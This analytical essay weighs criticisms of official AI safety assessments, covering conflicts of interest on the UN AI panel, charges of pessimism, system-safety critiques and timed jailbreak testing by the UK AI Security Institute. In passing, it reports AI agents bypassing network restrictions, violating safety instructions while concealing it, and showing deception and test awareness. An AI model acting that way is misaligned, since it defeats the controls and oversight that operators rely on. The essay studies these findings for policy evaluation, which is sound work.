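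Critics of the UN panel have objected to its use of company evidence, but mainly for claims about what AI can do rather than about the maturity of safety methods. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the panel warned about developers assessing the safety of their own systems, then relied heavily on evidence from developers, or from sources close to them, for its claims about capabilities. They want the panel to explain how it corrects for this.

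*Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, makes a sharper version of the complaint about a passage on dangerous hacking abilities. The passage's claims about Anthropic's Mythos model rest on two Anthropic web pages and a Mozilla blog post, whose author had taken part in Anthropic's programme for the model. If these sources skewed the panel's account, they made AI look too powerful. Neither criticism is evidence that the panel described a safeguard too favourably.

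### Money and careers

Tucker and colleagues, of the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, published their article in Tech Policy Press on 8 July 2026, soon after the UN preliminary report came out. They argued mainly that the panel had not shown how it protects its independence from companies or governments. The panel named its donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. The panel did not publish the amounts, any conditions the donors set, or declarations of its members' interests.

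They add that this "is not evidence of capture", meaning control of a body by the interests it is supposed to assess, and that they do not doubt the integrity of the panel's prominent members. They also do not claim that the panel misdescribed any particular safety method. Three of the four donors are governments, so the case for industry influence through funding depends on the Omidyar money, which is at most loosely connected to the companies that develop AI.

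The article has its own disclosures. Virginia Dignum belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press has itself received a grant from the Omidyar Network. Readers can take these facts into account, though neither makes the criticism wrong. Tucker and colleagues want readers to have the same kind of information about the panel.

According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The UN secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve its findings. This answers one question from Tucker and colleagues, whether the panel's text needs the kind of government approval that the climate panel's summaries do. The disclosure rule does not meet their request for publication, because members can disclose an interest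 to the UN without the public learning of it.

According to Peter Kahl, who writes about governance, the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on precautions where necessary, including recusal (staying out of a particular matter) (*One Expert, Many Seats*, 2026). So the panel seems to have had a system for managing conflicts of interest when it began.

The remaining dispute is about how much of the experts' declarations of interest outsiders should see. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. They favour publication for the UN panel because the panel itself has warned about the concentration of power in AI.

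Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) identifies panel members Joelle Barral as a senior director at Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse as a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory. These two could not decide a vote of the 40-member panel by themselves, but a specialist may have considerable influence over a passage in their own field.

On 25 September 2026 the British news outlet Byline Times published a more pointed accusation. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed", namely OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The accusation matters more than the missing donor amounts because it connects the panel to people with a stake in the companies. A conflict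 of interest could affect the panel's judgement, but showing that it did would require identifying a panel finding that the evidence did not support.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief on AI agents, which came out four days before Ahmed's article, is a poor example of industry influence. In its press release on the brief, the panel wrote that the immediate lesson of the incident at OpenAI was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. A panel trying to make OpenAI's safeguards look mature would be unlikely to write either of these things.

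Kahl focuses on Bengio. In April 2025 the British government announced that it would give Mila, the institute Bengio founded, a £720,000 contract without competition to employ the report's researchers and writers. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio also founded, later received a grant of up to £697,756 from the Alignment Project, a research programme of the UK AI Security Institute. Bengio sat on the programme's advisory board, which the government said had no role in choosing grants. Kahl presents these facts as questions for the institutions and says he is not making allegations against Bengio.

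These ties are mainly to a government, although the Alignment Project also receives money from industry. Experts can have interests quite unlike those of a company selling a chatbot. A scientist seeking funding for new safety methods has some reason to stress the failings of existing ones, which would make an assessment too harsh. There is no evidence that Bengio did this.

### Which way a company would push

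Even a company that could change an assessment would not always want it to sound reassuring. It may want customers and regulators to think its products are safe, but it may also want investors to think they are powerful, and some critics argue that alarming reports help with that. The 18 companies that reviewed the 2026 edition also have conflicting interests. A company that sells access to closed models benefits if safeguards for open-weight models look hopeless. Meta and Hugging Face, which have distributed open-weight models, have the opposite interest. Firms that sell safety testing gain if existing protections look weak.

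A single statement can serve several of these interests. Casper mentioned on the podcast that in 2025 the developers of Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and ChatGPT Agent published unusual warnings. They reported, based on their own tests, that the models might be starting to help inexperienced users automate cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons. Such a warning may be true, and although it makes a model look dangerous, it also makes the model look capable and its developer look honest.

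How far a reader should distrust a claim depends partly on the direction in which industry involvement shifted it. Suppose an assessment reports that a filter stops 60 per cent of attacks, and a reader learns that a company's involvement shifted the figure by ten percentage points. The correct figure is 50 per cent if the company raised it and 70 per cent if the company lowered it. A reader who considers both equally likely should still estimate 60 per cent, but with less confidence. A reader who is 80 per cent sure that the company raised the figure should estimate 54 per cent (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70).

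It is reasonable to expect companies to exaggerate how well their own safeguards work more often than they understate it, so some skepticism about their reports is sensible. There is much less reason for skepticism when a company reports that a method failed, or when the only connection is that an expert once received money from someone who also invested in AI.

No published account shows that a company caused a change to a sentence about a safety method. This is not very reassuring, because outsiders would need the companies' comments and the successive drafts to find such a change. Tucker and colleagues ask the UN panel to publish the evidence it receives and its responses to expert feedback. If Bengio's team did the same for the *International AI Safety Report*, anyone could read a company's comment on a safeguard and compare the report's wording before and after the comment.

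## The argument that the assessments were too pessimistic or speculative

The only complaint about tone that Bengio printed in the interim report came from Ireland's panel member, Ciarán Seoighe, who found the report too negative and feared that this would weaken its effect on policymakers. He did not cite a sentence about a safety method or claim that the writers had underrated one. Other critics suspect that cautious reviewers or AI companies made the assessments too favourable.

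Seoighe also asked for later editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democracy and the information people receive, and to describe regulation that could reduce these risks alongside technical solutions. He considered the neglect of human rights assessments a significant omission. Although Seoighe did not make the connection himself, these requests may be related to his complaint about tone, since a document that lists imperfect technical methods and omits other remedies will look bleaker than one that includes both.

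He sounded more satisfied in January 2025, when the first full edition came out. In an interview for Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025), he said the report was meant to ask "what can go wrong?" He said the writers had dealt with Ireland's objections about human rights in later drafts, and that Susan Leavy of University College Dublin had joined the core writing group. He compared AI to flight in the Wright brothers' time, early enough for governments to set rules. He did not repeat his complaint about tone, although the wording on safeguards had become harsher since May 2024. This suggests that the wording on safeguards was not what had bothered him, but one interview is weak evidence.

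Seoighe's explanation of the report's purpose justifies pessimism about risks better than pessimism about safety methods. Bengio and his colleagues had also set out to evaluate methods for reducing risk, and an evaluation should record what works. Only one of the five highlights in the interim report's executive summary is about such methods. It says that developers have various methods available, all with limitations. Its one example is the poor state of techniques for explaining a model's outputs, and it gives no example of a method that helps. A critic could reasonably call this unbalanced, though it is only one paragraph in a long document.

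Later editions recorded more progress. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues described safeguards as improving and noted that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks during the previous year. These documents explain how a developer plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. They are evidence of better planning, but a company can publish a good plan before it has a working safeguard.

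### Whether the standard was too strict

A more technical argument against the assessments is that the interim report applied too strict a standard when it stated that no existing technique provides a quantitative guarantee of safety. No critic appears to have made this argument, but it is a serious one.

A guarantee is much harder to obtain than a good test result. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a filter misses fewer than one dangerous request in a million. If the true rate were one in a million, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent tests would be (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent after about three million tests, so the filter would have to pass that many in a row. The tests would also have to resemble the requests people make later. Someone trying to beat the filter will look for requests the developer never tested, and can reuse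 any that work, so three million passed tests are weak evidence about that person's chances.

Most software also lacks such guarantees. Nobody can prove a bound on how often attackers will break into a web browser, yet people use browsers for banking, and developers repair flaws as they find them. Nuclear power, the interim report's example, is unusual in having guarantees. An official who reads only that AI lacks them may wrongly conclude that its safeguards are unusually bad.

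This argument is weaker where a single failure could do great damage. If a filter misses one in 10,000 harmful requests and receives ten million, 1,000 get through. That may be tolerable if they produce insulting jokes, but not if they produce usable instructions for a weapon. Flaws in a trained model are also harder to repair than flaws in a browser.

Bengio and his colleagues listed several kinds of method and observed that none came with a guarantee, but they did not write that a method needs one to be worth using.

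Guarantees are more realistic for privacy than for preventing harmful answers. The interim report's chapter on privacy suggested that developers might achieve strong guarantees by training a model on public data and then adapting it to sensitive records, such as medical ones, though they had rarely used these techniques in products. Such guarantees usually rest on a proof that limits how much anyone could learn about one person from the model. A proof is possible because researchers can define the leak precisely, whereas nobody has an equally precise definition of a harmful answer.

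The UN panel later used a stricter standard. Rudaw quotes its preliminary report: "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". A filter with a proven failure rate of one in a billion would have a quantitative guarantee, but it could still fail. Bengio's statement in the press release, which Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reproduced, was broader. He said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or because of malicious users, though much the same could be said of chemistry.

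The panel pointed to the missing guarantee, but its members also said that evidence of agents violating instructions was accumulating. The second point is more useful for judging safety methods, because researchers can check how often such violations happen and whether a safeguard makes them rarer.

One could also argue that discussing safety methods one at a time hides what they achieve together. Five safeguards that each miss 40 per cent of attacks seem weak individually, but if their failures are unrelated, only about 1 per cent of attacks get past all five (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). Casper's praise for the combined protections of closed models is close to this argument, but he was not criticising the report he had helped to write. Bengio and his colleagues had also recommended layered safeguards from the start, so the assessments did not conceal the principle.

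### Speculation about future failures

Critics have more directly accused other AI reports of speculation. According to *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), several experts complained that a threat report commissioned by the US government was built around catastrophic risks. That report, which is not one of the six official assessments, proposed policies including a new agency to license AI companies.

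Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, both contributed to the assessments, Narayanan as a senior adviser to the interim report and the 2026 edition, and Kapoor as a member of the 2026 writing group. They might seem likely to make the same complaint about the assessments, because they wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about AI hype. According to *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they also believe that policymakers can treat "speculative risk" as a separate category and give it lower priority. That reply comes from opponents at the AI Futures Project who expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years.

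Speaking to Ali (2025) in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, Kapoor complained of a "drastic shift" in the wider debate over the previous couple of years towards arguments based on speculation and existential risk. But he regarded the 2025 report as an important evidence-based overview, and thought it useful to set out where experts disagree because those areas often need more research.

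Kapoor's contribution to the 2025 report suggests one way an assessment could be too harsh. He argues that assessors should consider marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people can already do with existing technology. He cites a 2023 class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which showed that malicious people could use a language model to create a biological weapon, and says that all the information involved was also on Wikipedia.

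Suppose 1,000 people attempt a harmful task. With a search engine, 20 succeed, and with an unprotected chatbot, 22 succeed. A perfect filter on the chatbot would prevent two successes, and a filter that removes half the added danger would prevent one. A report that the second filter fails half the time would be accurate, but the failures would matter less than a reader might think.

The danger grows as models become more useful to attackers. If 200 of the 1,000 people succeed with the unprotected chatbot, the same filter leaves 90 additional successes. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that several companies had added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not establish that the models would help, but by then it was harder to dismiss the danger by arguing that the same information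 was on Wikipedia.

Yann LeCun has been blunter than Kapoor. As Meta's chief AI scientist, he called the idea that AI could threaten humanity "complete B.S.", as relayed by PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?* He was answering a Wall Street Journal question about whether people should be afraid of AI, not criticizing an official assessment.

Members of the UN panel have objected to alarming language. AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) reported that Joelle Barral said "investing in fear is not that helpful" on 21 September 2026, the day the panel released its brief on AI agents. She was answering a question about recent statements such as that of Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said developers believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. At the same event, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about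 the risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate".

Neither of them was criticising the panel's work, but Bengio's distinction is a good test of it. The panel was reporting events when it described how OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions. Its statement that the traditional model of safeguarding is "unravelling" covers much more than those events and is closer to extrapolation. That statement may be right, but it warrants less confidence than the description of the agents' behaviour.

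Bengio responded to the criticism that the assessments were speculative in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview published with the 2026 report. He said that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", but that researchers had since seen early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of being tested. He also pointed to an attack in late 2025 in which hackers, allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. In his view, models' ability to help hackers had grown much faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use.

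This is a good reply to anyone who still considered those risks imaginary in 2026, but anyone who gives it also concedes that the experts who discussed some of them in 2024 were relying on theory. That was reasonable as long as they were open about it, and Bengio and his colleagues wrote in the interim report that experts did not agree on how likely the worst outcomes were or when they might occur. Seoighe described a similar disagreement over the 2025 edition, in which some experts expected a loss of control fairly soon and others thought it could be decades away.

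According to the interim report, such disagreements arose partly because experts had different expectations about how well society's attempts to limit the risks would work. An expert's estimate of the danger therefore already includes a guess about safeguards. An official who takes a high estimate as evidence that safeguards are weak is treating that guess as a finding.

### The position of the United States

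The US government is the most powerful opponent of some of this work, but its stated objections are to regulation and the role of the United Nations. At the Paris summit in February 2025, a few weeks after the first full edition appeared, Vice President J.D. Vance warned that restricting AI would mean paralysing one of the most promising technologies in generations. Kapoor thought Vance was partly objecting to the idea that making AI safer requires shutting it down, which the 2025 report did not recommend.

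A US Commerce Department official sat on the advisory panel for the interim report, but Bengio and colleagues do not list the United States among the countries that nominated members for the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier versions and then declined to sign the final one. It is unclear whether the country objected to the content. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January, so it may just have been withdrawing from international projects. If the government published its comments on the drafts, outsiders could see whether any concerned safeguards.

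Later in February the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel, two of them American, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Desmarais, in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, quotes the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, who called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The panel did not publish a report until July, so she cannot have been objecting to its findings.

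American officials have continued to discuss AI policy in similar terms. Six days before the panel's preliminary report appeared, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg urged governments to approach AI through "the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) described President Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is". International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reported in October that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised "alarmism" while accepting that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable.

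None of these positions depends on how well safety methods work. A government could fully agree with the assessments about safeguards and still oppose regulation because it expected faster development to bring larger benefits.

### The evidence dilemma

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues defended the discussion of uncertain risks by describing an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities grow quickly, but evidence about the risks arrives slowly. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but people may suffer serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The UN panel made a similar argument in July, but its press release mentioned only the danger of waiting.

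Even an unconfirmed risk can justify precautions. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would be certain to prevent a $200 million loss if a suspected danger turned out to be real. It is worth requiring if the probability of the danger exceeds 5 per cent. An official who waited for proof would wait too long, so experts are right to report dangers that they consider possible but have not confirmed.

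The same example shows why they should not exaggerate the weaknesses of safety methods out of caution. If the safeguard works half the time, it is worth requiring only when the danger is more than 10 per cent likely. If, after reading a gloomy report, the official believes it works just 4 per cent of the time, the expected saving is at most $8 million, even if the danger is certain. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the official would not require it.

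## The argument that technical maturity was the wrong measure

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) argued that safety belongs to a whole system of people, organisations and software, and can't be judged by examining a model alone. The paper appeared a week after the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. Its author, Roel Dobbe, an engineer at Delft University of Technology, rejected the assumption that a safeguard works equally well wherever a company installs it, which officials usually make when they ask whether one is worth its cost. If he is right, no filter or training technique can be a mature safety measure by itself, even if its engineering is mature.

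### Reliability and safety

Dobbe's argument comes from system safety, an engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations. He relies mainly on Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, who says safety engineers must consider factors such as managers' attitudes and the effect of the law on accident investigations.

Leveson warns engineers not to confuse safety with reliability. A reliable component consistently does what its designers intended, which engineers can check by testing it. Whether it is safe depends on what happens around it. Dobbe sees this confusion in the 2025 report's statement that no method could reliably prevent overtly unsafe outputs, because the statement concerns only a model's outputs.

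He argues that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Very accurate facial recognition can still do grave harm, because it is more useful than a poor system to people who want to persecute a group. Weather forecasts in aviation are sometimes wrong, yet flying remains safe because crews get real-time measurements and train for sudden changes. The forecasts still have to be fairly good, because if they were wrong every day, crews would have to improvise far more often and some would make mistakes.

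### The same filter in two companies

Suppose two companies use the same AI agent to pay invoices, with the same filter to stop fraudulent ones. Each company receives 10,000 fraudulent invoices a year, and the filter misses 1 per cent of them, so 100 get through. A company can recover the money if it halts the agent within a day, which requires a clerk to report the payment, someone to check the report in time, and the checker to be able to stop the agent.

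At the well-run company, clerks report 80 per cent of the bad payments, and staff check 90 per cent of the reports in time and can halt the agent themselves. At the badly run company, clerks report 20 per cent, because earlier reports annoyed their managers. The checking team is too small and reaches half of the reports too late. Its members also need a sales director's permission to halt the agent, which he gives 40 per cent of the time.

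| | Well-run company | Badly run company |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent invoices the filter misses | 100 | 100 |
| Bad payments that clerks report | 80 | 20 |
| Reports that staff check in time | 72 | 10 |
| Cases in which the checkers halt the agent | 72 | 4 |
| Payments the company loses | 28 | 96 |

The badly run company loses more than three times as many payments, although any test of the filter would give the same result at both. To match the well-run company without changing its staff or rules, it would need a filter that missed about 0.29 per cent of fraudulent invoices.

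The example also shows that the filter's quality still matters. If the filter missed 5 per cent, the well-run company would lose 140 payments a year (500 × 0.28), more than the badly run company loses with the better filter. An official needs the error rate to work out the risk, but an assessor who reports only that rate has not supplied enough information.

### Flexibility and late repairs

Dobbe's further objection, which applies especially to general-purpose models, is that software has few physical limits. The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can do, but programmers can keep adding functions and, when something goes wrong, add another layer of software instead of redesigning the system. Dobbe, following Leveson, calls this the "curse of flexibility". The main limit is then how much complexity people can understand, and Leveson thinks the worst problems arise when nobody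 understands what the software should or should not do.

Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case. Its developers cannot explain its inner workings, and they expect other companies to build products on it for fields the developers may know little about.

Many of the methods in the official assessments are extra layers of this kind. Developers take a trained model as given, then adjust it with human feedback or put a filter around it. Dobbe argues that such repairs may come too late, because nobody can rule out unsafe outputs from a model so flexible and hard to understand. He wants designers to ask whether the surrounding system can tolerate those outputs, and to reconsider using the model if it cannot. The badly run company, for example, could let its agent prepare payments but not send them.

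The criticism fits some methods better than others. Developers who remove dangerous material from the training data act before the model exists, but they still have to guess which material will matter in uses they have not seen.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, which goes further than his argument supports. Even if nobody can certify a model as safe for every use, some uses may still be safe, such as drafting letters that a doctor reads before sending. Dobbe is more careful about practice, suggesting that many safety-critical settings may do better with simpler systems.

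### What the assessments included

Dobbe concedes that the 2025 report defines system safety and recognises the need for it at the start of the chapter on risk management, but he objects that the executive summary omits it. He is right that the term does not appear there, but the summary does cover some of the same issues: human oversight, the information that companies keep to themselves, and the competition that can lead companies to neglect risk management. It presents the last two as reasons why managing risk is difficult, and does not assess how well any company handles them.

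The writers had also said they would evaluate technical methods, so they chose that focus openly. Dobbe's criticism is still useful because a reader of the summary could easily mistake its verdict on techniques for one on safety. He makes a similar point about the glossary, which defines a "system" as models combined with parts such as interfaces and filters, but leaves out users and operators. That definition draws attention away from remedies such as staff training, working procedures and bans.

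Later assessments gave more space to organisations. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the section on technical safeguards takes up about 12 of the 50 pages on risk management, and other sections cover institutional challenges, companies' management practices and society's ability to withstand harm. The writing group for the second update also included Shalaleh Rismani, who wrote a paper with Dobbe in 2024 on finding hazards in AI systems (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025). Neither fact fully answers Dobbe's criticism, because he also objects to separating the technical from the social, and the 2026 edition still puts them in different sections.

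The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came closer to his position in September 2026. In the press release on the panel's agents brief, Bengio said that people could lose control of an AI system if it had the wrong goal, enough ability to pursue it, and an environment that did not stop it. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, called for "system-level assurance" covering both the AI and the system around it. She pointed to incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine, but warned that such practices may not be enough for more capable agents.

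### Diminishing returns

Stephen Casper, who led the 2026 section on technical safeguards, holds a view close to Dobbe's. On The AI Policy Podcast, he said that for every type of failure, better safeguards eventually have diminishing returns because human or institutional failures dominate the remaining risk. He called this the most important thing he had come to say.

Casper gave two examples of failures in well-known products that he said existing techniques could have prevented. In spring 2025, a version of ChatGPT became so eager to agree with users that it sometimes encouraged suicidal or delusional thinking. Around the start of 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced images that undressed thousands of people an hour. He thought OpenAI's risk team had failed to recognise the problem in time, and that xAI had not made prevention a priority.

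The podcast's host, Gregory Allen, had worked at the rocket company Blue Origin, where safety certification also covered management. He asked who wins if the chief executive wants to launch and the chief safety officer says it is unsafe. In the invoice example, the sales director usually wins.

Technical work brings diminishing returns as technical faults become rarer. Suppose technical faults cause 200 incidents a year and institutional failures cause 50. Halving the technical faults prevents 100 incidents, halving them again prevents 50, and a third halving prevents only 25. Even eliminating technical faults would leave the 50 incidents caused by institutional failures.

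Such a point must exist wherever institutional failures remain, but it is harder to establish whether developers have reached it. Casper thinks they are approaching it with closed models, but his evidence is a few incidents he chose himself. An assessor would need a larger collection of failures, sorted by whether a known technique would have prevented each one.

The year before, Casper (2025) had made a broader argument in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, comparing AI with nuclear technology. He wrote that engineers have made reactors and bombs that reliably do what their users want, but that the danger of nuclear war remains for institutional reasons. A commenter replied that inventing the strictest containment for dangerous viruses was not a waste of time just because some laboratories study them under weak precautions. Casper agreed that such containment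 was worth having, but objected that leading AI companies and their allies gave alignment, the work of making models pursue the intended goals, more attention than its usefulness justified.

In the same exchange, he said that developers were more likely than not already good enough at alignment. This view is far more favourable than the official assessments. Someone could accept his argument that institutions are the larger problem and still think the techniques are poor.

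### Whether a component can have a grade

Engineers in other fields grade components, and they have rules that limit what can be inferred from the grade. One international standard for electronic safety equipment has four "safety integrity levels". According to the definition reproduced by the OPC Foundation, a level is "not a property of a system, subsystem, element or component". A component rated at level 2 can support a protective function up to that level, but Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?* adds that the rating is not sufficient to achieve it.

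Aviation has a similar division. Under a *Technical Standard Order (TSO)*, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, can approve a part against a minimum standard without considering any particular aircraft. The manufacturer may then make the part, but nobody may install it until the FAA has separately approved it for a particular aircraft model.

An official assessment could treat safety methods in the same way. It could report how well a filter performed against certain attacks and state that the result is not a judgment of any company that uses the filter. Dobbe's argument does not rule out such a grade, provided someone else examines the company.

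The aviation rules would be difficult to copy for two reasons. The second approval depends on knowing the aircraft, but a general-purpose model goes into products its developer does not know about. Attackers also learn how to get around filters, so a filter's grade can go out of date much faster than an aircraft part's.

Grades for individual components suit some safety methods better than others. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), which was not about the official assessments, gives the example of a phishing email. The email may look like an ordinary message about a deadline, because only the web page it links to is malicious. A model that cannot see the page could refuse to write such emails only by refusing to write ordinary ones too. Good email scanners would do more to prevent the harm, and a test of the model would not measure them.

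Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for material such as child sexual abuse images, which is harmful however it is used. For such material, a model's refusal rate is much more informative. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, is closer to their position than the two titles suggest. It argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

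### Salvaggio on the UN panel's definition

In July 2026, Eryk Salvaggio made a related complaint about the UN preliminary report in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. Salvaggio compared the report's definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023, and the European Union restored "designed to operate" in its 2024 AI Act. The UN panel described machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or design. Salvaggio fears that governments will carry the omission into their policies.

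Salvaggio is right about the wording, but its effect is less certain. The European definition does not mention developers either, yet the AI Act gives them legal duties. A document can assign responsibility for AI outside its definition of the term. Salvaggio approves of one such passage, where the panel says that decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm, though he thinks much of the report undermines it.

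A better test would be how often the panel's findings on safeguards name someone who should act. The September press release gives him some support, because in it the panel blamed neglected cybersecurity without saying who had neglected it.

Salvaggio also argues that warnings about human extinction act as "free advertising", because they present the companies' products to the public as powerful. This is plausible, and one could test it by checking whether sales or investment rise after such warnings. But the panel's own statements would be unusual as advertising. In the July press release, as Xinhua reported, Bengio referred to growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour, and his co-chair, Maria Ressa, said that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits".

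Some of the starkest warnings also come from people who have left the companies. Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) mentions a research engineer who left Google DeepMind in July and said that it might already be "too late to avoid" humanity's eradication by AI. Such a warning might still help to sell AI by making the models sound powerful, but that would not make it false or give anyone a reason to think that safety methods are mature.

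### Too generous and too focused on models

These critics partly agree with both of the other camps. Dobbe did not say that the 2025 report overrated any technique, and its poor verdict on technical methods did not surprise him. But his argument implies that any verdict on model-level methods is too generous if readers take it as a verdict on safety. Salvaggio thinks that attention to what AI might do crowds out the question of who builds it to do those things. This objection resembles the complaint about speculation, but it would apply even if the dangers were well established.

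An official who accepted both points would give less weight to news of a better filter and to forecasts of what models may do, and would put more effort into inspecting companies. Inspectors would still need to know a good deal about the models.

Jeffrey Snover argues that AI is a component of a system and not a system itself, according to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard, where he is a fellow. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, he imagines a program that can answer only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However intelligent the model inside is, he writes, the program will not let it do anything else.

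This works when the surrounding software allows only two answers. The agents at OpenAI had far more freedom, and they got around their network restrictions. Better security might have contained them, and Tucker, Dignum and Ericson blame corporate oversight. But a company can decide how strong its restrictions must be only if it knows what the model can do and what it tends to try.

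## Later evidence on safeguards against misuse

A company that knows what its model can do must still find out whether its safeguards prevent misuse. More evidence exists on this than on most questions in the official assessments, because testers attack new models' safeguards and record how long it takes to bypass them.

### What the assessments said

In the May 2024 interim report, Bengio and his colleagues wrote that adversarial training made models more robust, but that attackers could usually get past the safeguards "with low to moderate effort". They described filters as "additional but generally imperfect layers of protection".

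The 2025 report's statement that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs" covers all current methods, including refusal training (teaching a model to decline harmful requests). Compared with the interim report's line about quantitative guarantees, the statement looks like a bigger change than it was. Bengio and his colleagues had already written in 2024 that existing methods had not reliably prevented overtly harmful outputs in real use, and that users could get round safeguards "with relative ease". The change between the two editions is therefore weak evidence that anyone softened or hardened the text.

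*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) gave a more mixed account. It said that training against attacks had "continued to improve in 2025", but that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards "around half of the time when given 10 attempts". It said that with layered safeguards, "harmful events can be prevented even if one layer fails". It also cited some evidence that the cost of getting round safeguards was "decreasing relative to the cost of developing and maintaining them", and said that protective techniques for open-weight models "remain immature".

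The February 2026 report has the most favourable wording. In their summary of safeguards, Bengio and colleagues called adversarial training "an effective method for making models resist attempts at misuse", but noted that problems with robustness persisted. They called content filters "a very effective way to reduce accidental harms and misuse risks", though they added that filters need extra computing power and are vulnerable to some attacks.

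### How testers measure a safeguard

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer meant it to refuse. The simplest test of a safeguard is to try a fixed list of known jailbreaks and count how many fail.

A model that resists 990 of the 1,000 jailbreaks on a test list scores 99 per cent, but a determined attacker needs only one of the ten that work.

Any list of known failures goes out of date. Bengio and his colleagues explained in the interim report that adversarial training generally requires an example of a failure before developers can correct it, and that a general-purpose model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to search them all. Training language models against some attacks has also made them less resistant to others.

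Letting people invent new attacks is a better test of safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research survey updated in August, reports that a crowd-sourced study of this kind collected over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI products. The total shows that the products were vulnerable, but not how vulnerable, because that depends on how many attempts participants made. The success rate would be over 60% if they had made 100,000 attempts, but only about 0.6% if they had made ten million.

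Testers can also give skilled attackers a target and measure how long they take to reach it. This method comes closest to measuring resistance to an adapting opponent, although the result depends on who the attackers are and how lucky they get.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses timed tests of this kind. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of work with more than 30 advanced systems. The testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests and produces answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

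AISI compared the safeguards of two leading AI systems, which it did not name, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Testers tried to get each system to help with biological misuse. An expert defeated the earlier system's safeguards in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later system's safeguards took more than seven hours to defeat, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

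Some retellings make this result sound more general than it was. In the British government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the passage about the 40-fold improvement does not mention biology. It also says the improvement came "between model generations", although AISI did not say the two systems came from the same developer.

The missing detail matters because biological misuse is one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. Xander Davies, a researcher at AISI, gave a talk the same month titled *State of Jailbreaks*. According to its summary (Davies, 2025), jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found that basic jailbreaks anyone could discover still worked on some very recent systems. Its researchers wrote that progress could look rapid or very muted, depending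 on which systems and requests one measured.

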